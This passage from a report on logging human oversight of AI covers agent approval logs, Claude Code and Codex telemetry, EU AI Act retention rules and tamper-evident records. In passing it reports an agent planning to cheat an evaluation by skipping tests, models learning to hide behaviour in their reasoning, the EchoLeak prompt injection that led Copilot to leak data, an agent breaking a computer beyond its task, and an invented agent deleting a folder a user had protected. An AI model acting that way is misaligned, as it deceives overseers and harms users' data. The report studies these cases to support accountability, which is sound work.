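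Another argument is that a draft is not the officer's statement. California's law adopts this position, which seems fair for the AI's unedited text. A lawyer should not be able to present the 21:00 draft as the officer's earlier account, since the officer had not yet agreed to any of it. But the law covers every AI-assisted draft except the official report, including one that an officer has spent an hour correcting by hand, and those corrections are the officer's words in any ordinary sense.

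The statute does not tell courts to exclude drafts, and it would be odd to make agencies keep them for years if nobody could use them. A draft can be evidence of the wording the officer was shown, even if it isn't evidence of what the officer believed. The 21:00 draft can't count as the officer's claim that Cole said "yeah", but it shows that the software had offered that wording before the officer signed a report containing a confession.

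## Recording approvals, refusals and interruptions of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions with software tools. It can delete files or send messages by itself, whereas an AI-drafted police report has no effect until an officer files it. Someone who disagrees with an agent may have to stop an action that has already begun, so the record has to show when they stepped in as well as what they decided.

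### How an agent's log builds up

An agent works in a loop. It starts with the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the user's request. The model writes its reasoning and a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. The software around the model, called scaffolding, checks whether the agent is allowed to run the command. If it is, the scaffolding runs it and passes the result back to the model, which chooses the next step. One user request can take hundreds of steps. An activity log stores the inputs and outputs of each step.

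The tool calls and results in an agent's log are better evidence of what it did than its written reasoning. The reasoning may contain a plan in plain words, as when an OpenAI agent, cited in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, wrote out a strategy for cheating on an evaluation by skipping tests. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, and developers who penalise a model for what it writes there can teach it to hide bad behaviour.

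### Before, during and after

Suppose the invented clinic has an agent send 200 appointment reminders, all with the wrong date. A receptionist could step in at three points.

| When | What happens | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The receptionist refuses permission and no reminder goes out | The proposed messages, the choices on the screen, and who refused |
| During | The receptionist presses "stop" at 10:05:00, after 60 reminders. The agent stops at 10:05:03, after 64 | Both times, and which reminders had gone out by each |
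| Afterwards | All 200 have gone out, so the receptionist sends 200 corrections | What the receptionist put right, what they couldn't, and how long the error lasted |

An entry that read "stopped by user" could describe either a refusal or an interruption. After a refusal, investigators most need the exact proposal, because the action never happened and left no other evidence. After an interruption, they need to know how far the agent had got. The software was at fault for the last four reminders because they went out after the receptionist pressed "stop".

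Undoing an agent's action rarely reverses all of its effects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that restoring a folder from a saved copy doesn't take back a notification that the agent has already sent. The record should therefore list each effect and whether anyone reversed it, rather than only marking the action "undone".

A person can interrupt an agent only if they are paying attention. In 2024, Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to a desktop computer and walked away. The agent carried on and made changes that left the computer unusable. Someone investigating a case like this would want to know whether anyone was at the keyboard. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can record the time a user spends typing and reading separately from the time its tools spend running. By default it exports these totals once a minute, so an investigator could tell only roughly whether anyone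 was there.

### What to report and what to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes a framework that sorts the causes of an incident into three kinds:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, system prompt and scaffolding.
- Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent had.
- Cognitive errors are mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term describes the agent's visible behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

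The paper applies these categories to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. The scaffolding had failed to filter the instructions (a system factor), and the email was in an inbox that Copilot could read (a contextual factor). Copilot had either mistaken the instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway (a cognitive error). Public information was not enough to show which, so investigators would need the email, Copilot's reasoning and its outputs.

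The framework separates what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep in case investigators ask for it, mainly because full logs contain private data.

| Information | Put in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A redacted log, or the parts that reveal nothing sensitive | Every input and output of the model and scaffolding, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
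| System | The exact model and system version, its settings, and links to public documents | Design and training documents, and a list of changes in each version |
| Tools | Which tools the agent had and what they allowed it to do | What the agent did with each tool, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The paper also has a table of 18 kinds of information that investigators may need, from system prompts to tool errors, but none is a person's approval or refusal. A company might store these decisions under "scaffolding component logs", since the scaffolding usually asks for permission. But it could also keep everything in the table and still have no record of these decisions. EchoLeak would not have exposed this gap, because the attack required no action from the user.

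Similarly, the three kinds of cause cover faults in the agent and its surroundings, but a user approving a dangerous command without reading it doesn't clearly fit any of them.

The table needs a nineteenth entry, for human decisions. Most fields in the clinic's decision records would suit an agent too, but an agent's log needs a few more details:

- the choices on offer when the agent asked
- whether the user interrupted the action or undid it
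- whether a person, a preset rule or other software decided
- any new instruction that came with a refusal
- the identifier of the tool call, to connect the decision with its result

This entry would help investigators test for all three kinds of cause. If an agent went ahead after a refusal, the scaffolding might have failed to block the action, the user's reply might have been unclear, or the model might have misread it. The organisation also needs a secure way to turn an anonymised identifier back into a name, or investigators won't know whom to interview.

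### What Claude Code records

Coding agents are a useful test of these ideas because their makers publish their log formats. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the guide to Claude Code's logs, describes a "tool_decision" event that records whether the agent got permission to use a tool and which of six labeled sources the decision came from.

| Label | Decision | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| user_temporary | Accept | The user chose "Yes", either once or, for reading and editing files, for the rest of the session |
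| user_permanent | Accept | The user chose "Yes" and told Claude Code not to ask again |
| user_reject | Reject | The user chose "No" |
| user_abort | Reject | The user closed the question without answering |
| hook | Either | A script that runs automatically at this point decided |
| config | Either | A preset rule or setting decided, or the request for permission failed |

These labels are much more useful than a plain "accepted" or "rejected" because an investigator can usually tell whether a person or a rule made the decision, and whether the user refused or just closed the question. Anthropic uses the same labels in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work.

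The "config" label covers company policy, the user's own saved rules, permission the user gave earlier in the session, and tools that Claude Code treats as safe. The event doesn't record which of these applied, so an investigator can't tell from it whether the security team allowed a command months ago or the user allowed it five minutes earlier.

A "user" label also doesn't always mean that someone made a decision at that moment. When a script runs Claude Code without a person at the screen, actions that match a saved rule get the label "user_permanent". Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code used "user_reject" when a permission request failed for technical reasons, so an older log may record technical failures as user refusals.

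An organisation has to turn on the export of these events. By default, each exported entry contains the name of the tool but not the command. If a user refuses to let the agent delete a folder, the entry shows only that they rejected a command. A separate setting adds the command's text.

Refused edits to files are harder to recover. Anthropic lists no field in the decision event for the text of a proposed edit, even with that setting on. An investigator would have to look for the text in the session transcript, which is kept on the user's computer and which Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default, or in copies of the full exchange with the model, if the organisation chose to store them. Those copies always omit the model's extended reasoning.

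The event also has no field for the user's reason. A user who refuses a command may explain why in their next message, but the default export stores only that message's length.

An action recorded as accepted may also have been edited. The software that handles permission can change a command before allowing it. The decision entry may then contain the original command, while the result entry contains the changed one. Anyone investigating an accepted action should compare the two entries.

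Claude Code can also record how long the agent waited for permission, through an optional feature still in testing. The wait time doesn't show whether the user read the command. Another event records changes to the permission mode, including a switch to the mode that bypasses permission checks. If a user's approvals suddenly stop, an investigator can use this event to check whether the user had turned off the permission checks.

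Anthropic lists no specific event for stopping a running command or for undoing a command. An organisation that needs those records will have to create them separately.

The records don't always identify the person who made a decision. If developers sign in with a Claude account, each event includes their email address. If they connect with an access key or through a cloud provider, each event includes only identifiers for the installation and the session, and the organisation has to add names itself.

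### What Codex records

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a sandbox that limits where it can write files and whether it can use the internet. With the usual settings, it asks permission only to go beyond those limits. Most of its actions therefore involve no approval, so an investigator needs to know what the limits were. Codex can record the sandbox and approval settings at the start of each conversation, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*.

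As with Claude Code, an organisation must turn on Codex's export. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a decision event that records whether Codex got approval and whether the answer came from the user or from the configuration. Codex also has a setting that sends eligible requests to a second AI agent instead of the user. A change to Codex's code in March 2026 gave this reviewer its own label, "automated_reviewer", without which an investigator could mistake an AI's approval for a person's.

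*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company itself uses these records. When security software flags unusual activity on a computer, an AI system reads the Codex logs, including the original request, the approvals and the results. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the event was expected, a harmless mistake or a real problem. This is a plausible use of approval records, but OpenAI gives no example of a case they helped to solve.

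OpenAI also includes justifications in its preset rules. For example, one rule lets Codex view proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where developers share code, on the grounds that the access is read-only. A single sentence can thus record the reason for thousands of automatic approvals, but it helps an investigator only if the log identifies the rule. Claude Code's event does not identify the rule, and OpenAI's published descriptions of its event mention only "config" or "user".

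### A shared format that doesn't yet cover approvals

Both companies export their logs through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. The project is developing common names for AI activity so that logs from different products are compatible. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model that produce a response or a request to use a tool, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the work of agents.

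These names are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported that the conventions were still in "Development" status in May. An earlier release replaced the field "gen_ai.system", which identifies the AI's provider, with "gen_ai.provider.name". Claude Code's documentation still lists the old name, so an investigator who searched several products' logs for the new name could miss Claude Code's entries.

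The conventions also lack a standard way to record who approved an action. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader*, a company newsletter, argues that agent logs need authorisation records and approval evidence that the conventions don't yet cover. Claude Code, for example, uses an OpenTelemetry name for a tool call's identifier, but its own names for the decision and its source. It records "accept" or "reject", while OpenAI describes "approved" or "denied". Translating between these terms is easy, but it can't recover whether a person refused or didn't answer if a product never stored the difference.

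*TRACCIA* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial product that adds digital fingerprints to OpenTelemetry records to make tampering detectable. Fingerprints, like digital signatures, can't recover an approval that the agent never logged.

Investigators may also need to work backwards from a faulty line of code. When Claude Code saves a set of changes, called a commit, it can log the commit's identifier. A developer can then trace the faulty line to the commit, then to the session, and then to the user's decisions. This doesn't work if the user makes the commit by hand, and the log doesn't show which lines the AI wrote. The signed record proposed in *Agentic process evidence* is one attempt to keep such information with the code.

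### Logs for finding bugs

*When Agents Act Unwatched* concludes that agent logs serve debugging more than accountability. The study examined 63 public documents about agents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest were sources such as technical guides and governance frameworks. One researcher judged how clearly each document described various functions.

| Function | Documents that described it clearly |
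|---|---|
| Monitoring or a log of the agent's steps | 37 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| An independent check of the agent's work | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge an action | 1 |

Another 40 documents only partly described checkpoints. Many documents in the study mentioned human review or similar safeguards without explaining when the review happened or what the reviewer could see.

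The numbers depend on one person's judgement, and the researchers chose documents with plenty of technical detail. People writing research papers also have more reason to explain how an agent works than how a customer can complain about it. This doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the other 17 sources showed it too, with nine clear descriptions of logs and one of a checkpoint. The study measured what organisations publish, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* acknowledges that they may have controls they don't describe.

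Claude Code's documentation describes permission decisions in detail, which is more encouraging than these figures. However, the tool's default settings fit the paper's conclusion better, because they let a company count how often users refuse commands but not see which commands they refused.

### A refusal and a later deletion

In an invented case, a developer asks a coding agent to free up space on a shared server. The agent asks to delete a folder called "exports". The developer refuses and tells it to keep the folder. The agent then runs the team's clean-up script, which a preset rule allows because people use it every day. The script empties several folders, including "exports", and the next morning a colleague finds that customer files are missing.

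With an export like Claude Code's, the log would contain roughly this:

| Time | What happened | Default log | Log with commands and messages turned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:31 | The developer refuses the deletion | Command rejected by user | "Delete exports" |
| 14:02:50 | The developer gives a new instruction | Message of 44 characters | "Keep that folder. Find space somewhere else." |
| 14:03:05 | A rule allows the script | Command accepted by config | "Run clean-up" |
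| 14:03:09 | The script finishes | Command succeeded | "Run clean-up" |

The default log would make the system look healthy because it would show that the developer refused one command, a rule allowed another, and that one ran without errors. A published approval rate would count one refusal and one acceptance. The fuller log is more useful, but the word "exports" doesn't appear in either entry for the clean-up, so a search for the missing folder by name would find only the refusal.

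Claude Code gives the same prompt identifier to everything that follows from one user message. The developer's new instruction would start a new identifier, so an investigator who searched only for the clean-up's identifier would miss the refusal. The session identifier would connect the refusal to the clean-up, unless the developer had cleared the conversation in between, which starts a new session.

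To link the refusal to the deletion, the log needs to record what each command affected as well as its text.

| Field | Refused command | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Call and session | Call 17, session 204 | Call 18, session 204 |
| Command | Delete exports | Run clean-up script, version 6 |
| Decided by | The developer | Rule 12, which the server team wrote |
| Reason | "Keep that folder." | "Allows routine clean-up." |
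| Folders affected | exports (proposed) | exports, cache and temp (actual) |
| Files removed | None | 3,120, including 212 from exports |
| Earlier refusal for the same folder | None | Call 17 |

Software could fill in the last row automatically by listing the files before and after each command, then comparing the folders that changed with those in earlier refusals. This follows from the advice in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* to keep a tool's state before and after use. A list of file names takes little space, but making one after every command could slow work on a large server.

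A match doesn't prove that the agent ignored the developer. Someone might refuse to let an agent delete a folder during a backup but be willing to have it deleted an hour later. The entry should therefore state only that the command affected a folder involved in an earlier refusal, and leave the explanation to investigators. Matching would be harder for actions that don't involve files. If a user refused to let an agent email a customer list, and the agent later pasted the list into a shared document, the two entries might have no folder or file name in common.

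An investigator could use the linked entries to check three possible causes. The rule might have allowed the script by name, regardless of what it would delete. The agent might have lacked the information that the script emptied "exports", or it might have had that information and failed to connect it with the developer's instruction. The log can help separate the last two causes, because it should contain an entry for reading the script if the agent opened it before running it. If there is such an entry, the investigator should look at how the model handled the refusal. If there isn't, the team should first make the agent check what a script deletes before running it. In either case, the team should narrow rule 12.

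## How long to keep the records and how to protect them

In the clean-up case, a colleague noticed the missing files the next morning. If nobody had noticed for six weeks, Claude Code would by default have deleted the session transcript, which may have been the only record of the developer's instruction, "Keep that folder." Decision records need to last longer than it takes people to discover harm, and they need protection from alteration and misuse.

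### Cockpit recordings that ran out too soon

For years, American airliners only had to keep the last two hours of cockpit audio. The voice recorder runs in a loop, so it records over the oldest audio for as long as it has power, even after landing.

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737 MAX, minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely. Everyone knew about the emergency immediately, but nobody pulled the cockpit voice recorder's circuit breaker in time, and the recorder recorded over the emergency. The head of the NTSB said investigators had lost recordings this way in ten cases since 2018.

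Recordings of near misses are even easier to lose. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet almost landed on a San Francisco taxiway where four airliners were waiting. The crew pulled up and landed normally on the second attempt. The aircraft flew again the next morning, before senior staff at the airline realised how serious the event had been, and the recorder overwrote the recording of the near miss.

A stricter shutdown procedure might have saved the Alaska recording, but probably not the Air Canada one, because nobody in charge yet knew there was anything to save. Longer recordings help in both cases. The NTSB asked for 25-hour recordings in 2018, and a US law of May 2024 requires 25-hour recorders on newly built airliners and gives airlines until May 2030 to fit them to older planes.

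Keeping 25 hours of recordings is usually enough in aviation, where people tend to notice a serious event within a day. But a patient who gets bad advice from an AI may not fall ill for months, and a rejected job applicant may learn only years later that software ranked the applications.

### Setting a period from discovery delays

An organisation can use its past errors, including those that didn't involve AI, to estimate how long to keep records. For example, the invented clinic could list 20 harmful errors in messages to patients and count the days from when each message was sent to when someone first suspected harm.

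| Days until someone suspected harm | Errors | Errors found by then |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 9 | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| 31 to 180 | 6 | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| 181 to 365 | 2 | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| 366 to 610 | 2 | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| 900 | 1 | 20 of 20 (100%) |

If the clinic deleted records after 180 days, it would have nothing left to examine in a quarter of these cases. To cover 95% of them, it needs to add up three periods:

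- 610 days for someone to suspect harm
- 30 days for the complaint to reach a person who can stop the deletion
- 90 days of earlier records, so that investigators can look for warnings and see how people normally worked

The total is 730 days, or two years. Without the 90 days, which are easy to forget, the clinic might still have the nurse's edit but not the colleague's rejection two weeks earlier. Covering the slowest case too would take 1,020 days, nearly three years. That may be worth it for texts, but not for images of the whole screen.

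The list is biased towards short delays because it contains only errors that someone has found. A clinic that has used AI drafts for two years can't yet have seen an AI error that took three years to find. It should therefore treat the result as a minimum and repeat the calculation every year. It should also look at what the slow cases were, because one missed cancer referral found after 900 days could matter more than nine wrong dates that patients noticed within a month.

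### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act sets a minimum retention period of six months, but only for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first, listed in Annex III, is stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The second is AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A tool that drafts replies to patients isn't automatically in either group.

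The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The table draws on *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, as well as activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
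|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life |
| 13 | Provider | Explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

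Keeping the logs for six months may not be enough, because both retention articles also require the period to suit the system's intended purpose. If harm from a hiring tool usually takes a year to surface, a company would struggle to defend deleting the logs after six months. But other laws, especially data protection laws, can require a shorter period. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents they already hold under financial services law.

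The duty to keep logs covers only what the system generates automatically. If a reviewer explains a rejection in an email to a manager, neither article requires anyone to keep the email.

None of these articles explicitly requires a log of overrides. Under Article 12, the system must be able to log events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation. A provider could reasonably count overrides among these events, since a sudden rise in them may be the first sign of a fault. Another provider could log only technical errors and argue that it had complied. DLA Piper, a law firm, advises organisations to record and analyse overrides.

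#### The one case where the log must identify the reviewers

The Act specifies that logs must identify the people who verify results only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces from a street camera with a database. Under Article 12(3), the log must cover at least:

- when each use began and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
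- the people who verified the result

Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Even this list leaves out what the reviewers decided. Suppose one officer confirms a match and another rejects it. A log with both names, the photograph, the database and the times would contain everything on the list, but it wouldn't show an investigator that the officers had disagreed.

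#### When the duties begin

The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Guides written before the EU postponed the rules in July 2026 may still give August 2026 as the start date. Systems already on the market when the rules begin generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, so some may run for years without the required logs.

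### Unfinished logging standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules, attributes the burden on companies partly to late technical standards. Two of these cover logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logs, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it. Both are voluntary, but once the EU has formally listed a European standard, regulators presume that systems conforming to it meet the matching legal requirements.

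*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply. According to the European Parliament, the only harmonised standard published under the Act by October 2026 was on quality management.

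The international draft is clearer than the Act about human intervention. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technical association VDE, the draft has three triggers for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, which covers interventions by users or operators. An override would fall under human oversight. But most of the details VDE lists concern technical faults, such as error codes, severity, retries and recovery. The list includes user identifiers only "where privacy permits", and it doesn't include a reviewer's reason or the text before and after an edit.

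The table of contents of the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has an entry for "natural persons involved in review", but it falls under remote biometric identification. A separate European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Organisations that want to record edits and rejections would be unwise to wait for these standards, since they may still have to design the most useful fields themselves.

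### Making changes detectable

After an incident, the organisation under investigation usually controls the records. A tamper-evident record is stored so that later changes can be detected. A common method uses hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one.

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The software calculates each entry's own hash from everything else in the entry, including that earlier hash. The table shows three entries from the invented clinic, with made-up four-character hashes. A common type of real hash has 64 characters.

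| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 May: colleague discards the draft, "Wrong. She stopped this on 6 May." | None | a41f |
| 2 | 26 May: nurse corrects the date and sends the message | a41f | 7c20 |
| 3 | 2 June: hospital reports that the patient was admitted | 7c20 | e9b3 |

Suppose that on 3 June a manager wants to hide the colleague's warning and changes the reason in entry 1 to "Too long".

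1. An investigator's software recalculates the hash of entry 1 and gets 58d2. Entry 2 still contains a41f, so the software detects the change.
2. To cover this up, the manager puts 58d2 into entry 2. That changes entry 2's own hash to 91ee, which doesn't match the 7c20 in entry 3.
3. The manager corrects entry 3 as well, and its hash becomes 03bc. The three entries now match one another perfectly.
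4. However, the clinic's software had sent e9b3 to an outside company on 2 June. The chain now ends in 03bc, so the investigator knows that someone has rewritten it.

A chain that stays entirely under the clinic's control therefore protects only against clumsy changes. Someone outside the clinic has to hold a recent hash, or the software has to sign each entry with a secret key that the clinic's staff can't use. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* recommends a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which the agent can't access the signing key or the stored receipts.

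If the manager deleted entry 3, the first two entries would still form a valid chain, but the outside copy of e9b3 would expose this too. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, suggests numbering the entries and adding a marker at the end. An investigator who receives entries 0 and 2 can then tell that entry 1 is missing.

Like a digital signature, a hash chain can't show that an entry was true or that nothing was left out. If the clinic's software never logged discarded drafts, the nurse's edit would become entry 1 and the entry numbers would have no gap.

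The post argues that the Act in effect requires records that an outsider can check without trusting the company. That goes beyond the text of Article 12, which doesn't mention tampering or outside checks. Help Net Security's article acknowledges that the Act doesn't require tamper-proof logs, but argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed. That claim is too strong, because investigators can compare an ordinary log with copies in other systems and with what people remember. Both writers develop tools for signing logs, so they have an interest in a strict reading. Still, a hash chain takes little effort to add, and it would help an honest clinic prove that it hadn't rewritten the colleague's warning.

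A hash chain can make it harder to delete personal data, since removing a patient's details from an old entry would break the chain. The clinic can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the text on schedule. Someone could still guess a short text such as "Wrong date" by hashing likely phrases until one matched, so the software should add a long random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text.

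### Protecting patients and staff

A single decision record may contain details of a patient's illness and a nurse's mistake. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires. The calculation from discovery delays also helps an organisation justify how long it keeps records, because "we keep drafts for two years to investigate harm, and 95% of past errors came to light within 20 months" is a much better justification than "we might need them".

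The clinic can also store names separately. The nurse's decision record would contain a code, such as R17, and a protected list would link the code to a name. Only two people in charge of patient safety could open the list, and the system would log every lookup. This prevents casual browsing, though a colleague who remembered the rota might still guess who R17 was on the morning of 26 May.

Access rules should cover deleting logs as well as reading them. Under the draft international standard, as VDE describes it, organisations decide who may read, write or delete logs. They may give access to outsiders only if the outsiders have permission, can keep the logs secure and will delete them when they no longer need them.

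Aviation has faced a similar conflict over recording people at work. American law generally bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings to the public, although the agency can publish transcripts of the relevant parts. FAA rules also bar using the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences. The clinic could adopt a policy of using decision records only to investigate harm and fix the system, but it couldn't promise that a court would never see them.

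Under Article 26, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. The clinic should tell nurses both that an AI drafts their messages and that the software times how long they look at each draft. Where data protection law requires the deployer to assess the risks to people's privacy, the deployer must also use the information the provider supplied about the system in that assessment.

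#### A log without the reviewer's name

The company in *Engaged AI Governance* whose logs identified only the customer organisation is a small startup that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. Two developers spent 32 hours over two days setting up the logging software. After a technical problem on the first day, the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer was waiting for a delivery.

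The company had no legal duty to record the reviewer, although the study treats the omission as a gap under Article 12(3)(d). That provision covers only remote biometric identification, and the company's products weren't high-risk. The developers had built the log mainly to find bugs, and the customer's name was often enough for that. In a workshop, the team also rated requirements that mainly served auditors and regulators as having little impact for the effort.

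Each customer could reduce the privacy problem by giving its reviewers codes and keeping the list of names itself. The startup's log would then record that reviewer 6 at a certain factory had approved an output, but only the factory could identify reviewer 6. Each reviewer would still need a separate login.

#### Zero-retention contracts

Some AI companies offer zero-retention contracts, under which they don't store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering a request. This is good for patients' privacy, since fewer organisations hold their data. But unless the clinic saves the AI's first draft, no copy of it will remain.

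The Act may not prevent this, because its retention duties cover only logs under an organisation's control. A company that supplies a language model may also not count as the provider of a high-risk system that another company builds with it. A clinic that signs a zero-retention contract should therefore make sure its own software saves each draft before showing it to the reviewer, and test this by retrieving a draft from several months earlier. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system.

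### Stop deleting as soon as someone suspects an incident

Once someone suspects an incident, the organisation should suspend automatic deletion before it tries to establish what happened. If it expects a lawsuit or an investigation, the suspension becomes a legal hold (an order to stop deleting relevant records), and courts can penalise organisations that lose evidence after that point. A false alarm does little harm, because the organisation can lift the suspension once it has ruled out an incident.

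The clinic should decide in advance who can give the order to preserve records, including at weekends, and list every place where those records might be. For an AI drafting tool, these could include the clinic's messaging system, the health record and the AI company's servers. For a coding agent, they could include transcripts on individual laptops. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider immediately of a serious incident, which is separate from the provider's own reports to regulators. The same message can ask the provider to stop deleting its copies.

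Near misses need an automatic version of this step, since often nobody will raise an alarm. If a reviewer presses "discard as unsafe", the software could exempt that record and other drafts from the same day from deletion until someone has examined the record.

Suppose the clinic's drafting tool deletes everything after 30 days. When the hospital phones on 2 June, the drafts from 1 and 2 May, the first to use the outdated medication list, are already gone. The colleague's discarded draft will be deleted on 11 June and the nurse's on 25 June. If the clinic waits a week to meet about the complaint, it will lose another week of drafts that may contain the same error, and with them its best chance of finding the other patients who received them.

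## Working out after an incident whether oversight was real

Once the clinic has stopped deleting records, an investigator can ask whether the nurse had a fair chance of catching the tablet advice, and whether the clinic's reviewers usually catch errors like it. The investigator can largely answer the first question from the two decision records. Answering the second takes a month of records and some arithmetic, which organisations are tempted to skip if they already have a rejection rate to quote.

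### The investigation, in order

1. Secure the records. Someone from outside the team under investigation should copy them and store a hash of each file, so that nobody can argue later about which version the investigator read. The clinic's manager shouldn't do this, because one question is what the manager knew.
2. Build one timeline from all the systems, after correcting for clocks that disagree. The clinic's timeline should start on 1 May, when the AI's copy of the medication lists stopped updating, well before the nurse opened the draft.
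3. Restore what the reviewer saw, using the stored draft, that day's version of the software and the nurse's own access rights. An administrator who opens the same draft may see buttons that the nurse never had.
4. Test whether the reviewer had the time and authority to intervene.
5. Search for earlier rejections of the same fault.
6. Interview the people involved, including some who never handled the draft, such as whoever set the nurses' permissions.
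7. State what the records cannot settle.

An investigator may also need to reconstruct what the AI saw. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that this can be difficult because an agent's instructions come from several places, including the task, the software around the model and the model's provider.

Authority is fairly easy to test. The investigator can open a test copy of the draft with the nurse's access rights and try to change the tablet line. If the software blocks the change, that is better evidence than a policy document.

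Establishing whether the nurse had enough time takes more work. The investigator can ask several nurses to open the medication list on the test system and compare it with the draft. If this takes them about 20 seconds, an 11-second review can't have included it. The investigator can then check how much time the clinic allowed. A nurse with half an hour to clear 90 drafts has 20 seconds for each, which is enough to make the comparison but not to correct a draft or pass it to a doctor.

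Investigators should search for earlier rejections by content as well as by reason code. At the clinic, they would check every discarded or edited draft that mentions a medicine and relied on the list copied on 1 May, then emails and IT help desk requests. Kirgis and colleagues advise that a search for rare, serious events should miss as few as possible, because people can easily discard false alarms by hand. A search of formal reports alone would have missed the Lion Air captain's use of the cutout switches, which he left out of both his reports.

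Interviews come late because an investigator who has seen the restored screen asks better questions. But memories fade, so the earlier steps should take days, not weeks. If they will take longer, the investigator should ask the nurse for a short account straight away.

Janssen's criterion, whether someone could reliably work out the answer from the record alone, is a good way to sort the findings at the end. For the nurse's message, they might look like this:

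| Question | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the tablet advice? | The AI | The stored first draft |
| Could the nurse have stopped the message? | Yes, by passing it to a doctor, if a doctor was available | The nurse's access rights, tested on a copy |
| Did the nurse check the medication list? | Almost certainly not during this review | The panel was closed, and the software logs every opening |
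| Did the nurse read the tablet line? | The records cannot settle this | Times don't show what a person read |
| Did the clinic know about the fault? | The colleague did; the investigator found no sign that a manager did | The draft discarded on 12 May, and a search for reports |

### What a 3% rejection rate leaves out

Suppose the clinic's AI wrote 2,000 drafts in a month. Reviewers rejected or substantively edited 60 of them and accepted the other 1,940, some with trivial changes. The manager cites the 60 as proof that the staff are checking, while the patient's lawyer cites the 97% acceptance rate as proof that they aren't.

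Neither conclusion follows, because the rate doesn't show how many drafts were faulty. A rate of 3% is a perfect result if there were 60 faulty drafts and the reviewers stopped them all, but a very poor one if there were 600, because at least 540 got through.

To find out, the clinic asks an independent clinician to read all 60 of the rejected or edited drafts and a random sample of 200 accepted ones. The clinician finds faults in 40 of the 60 and in 4 of the 200. The share of faults that reviewers caught then follows in four steps:

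1. In the sample of accepted drafts, 4 of 200 were faulty, or 2%.
2. If the same is true of all 1,940 accepted drafts, about 39 faulty ones got through.
3. Adding the 40 that reviewers caught gives about 79 faulty drafts in the month.
4. Reviewers therefore caught 40 of about 79, or roughly half.

The lawyer is wrong that nobody was checking. Reviewers stopped 60 drafts, and 40 of them (67%) were faulty. About 4% of all drafts were faulty, so 60 picked at random would have included only two or three faulty ones. The manager's claim is true but incomplete, because about as many faulty drafts reached patients as the staff stopped.

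The estimate of one half is very uncertain because it rests on only four faulty drafts. Each faulty draft in the sample stands for nearly ten in the full set, so finding three would have raised the estimate to 58%, and finding five would have lowered it to 45%. Finding 4 in 200 is reasonably compatible with true fault rates from about 0.55% to 5.04% (the 95% confidence interval).

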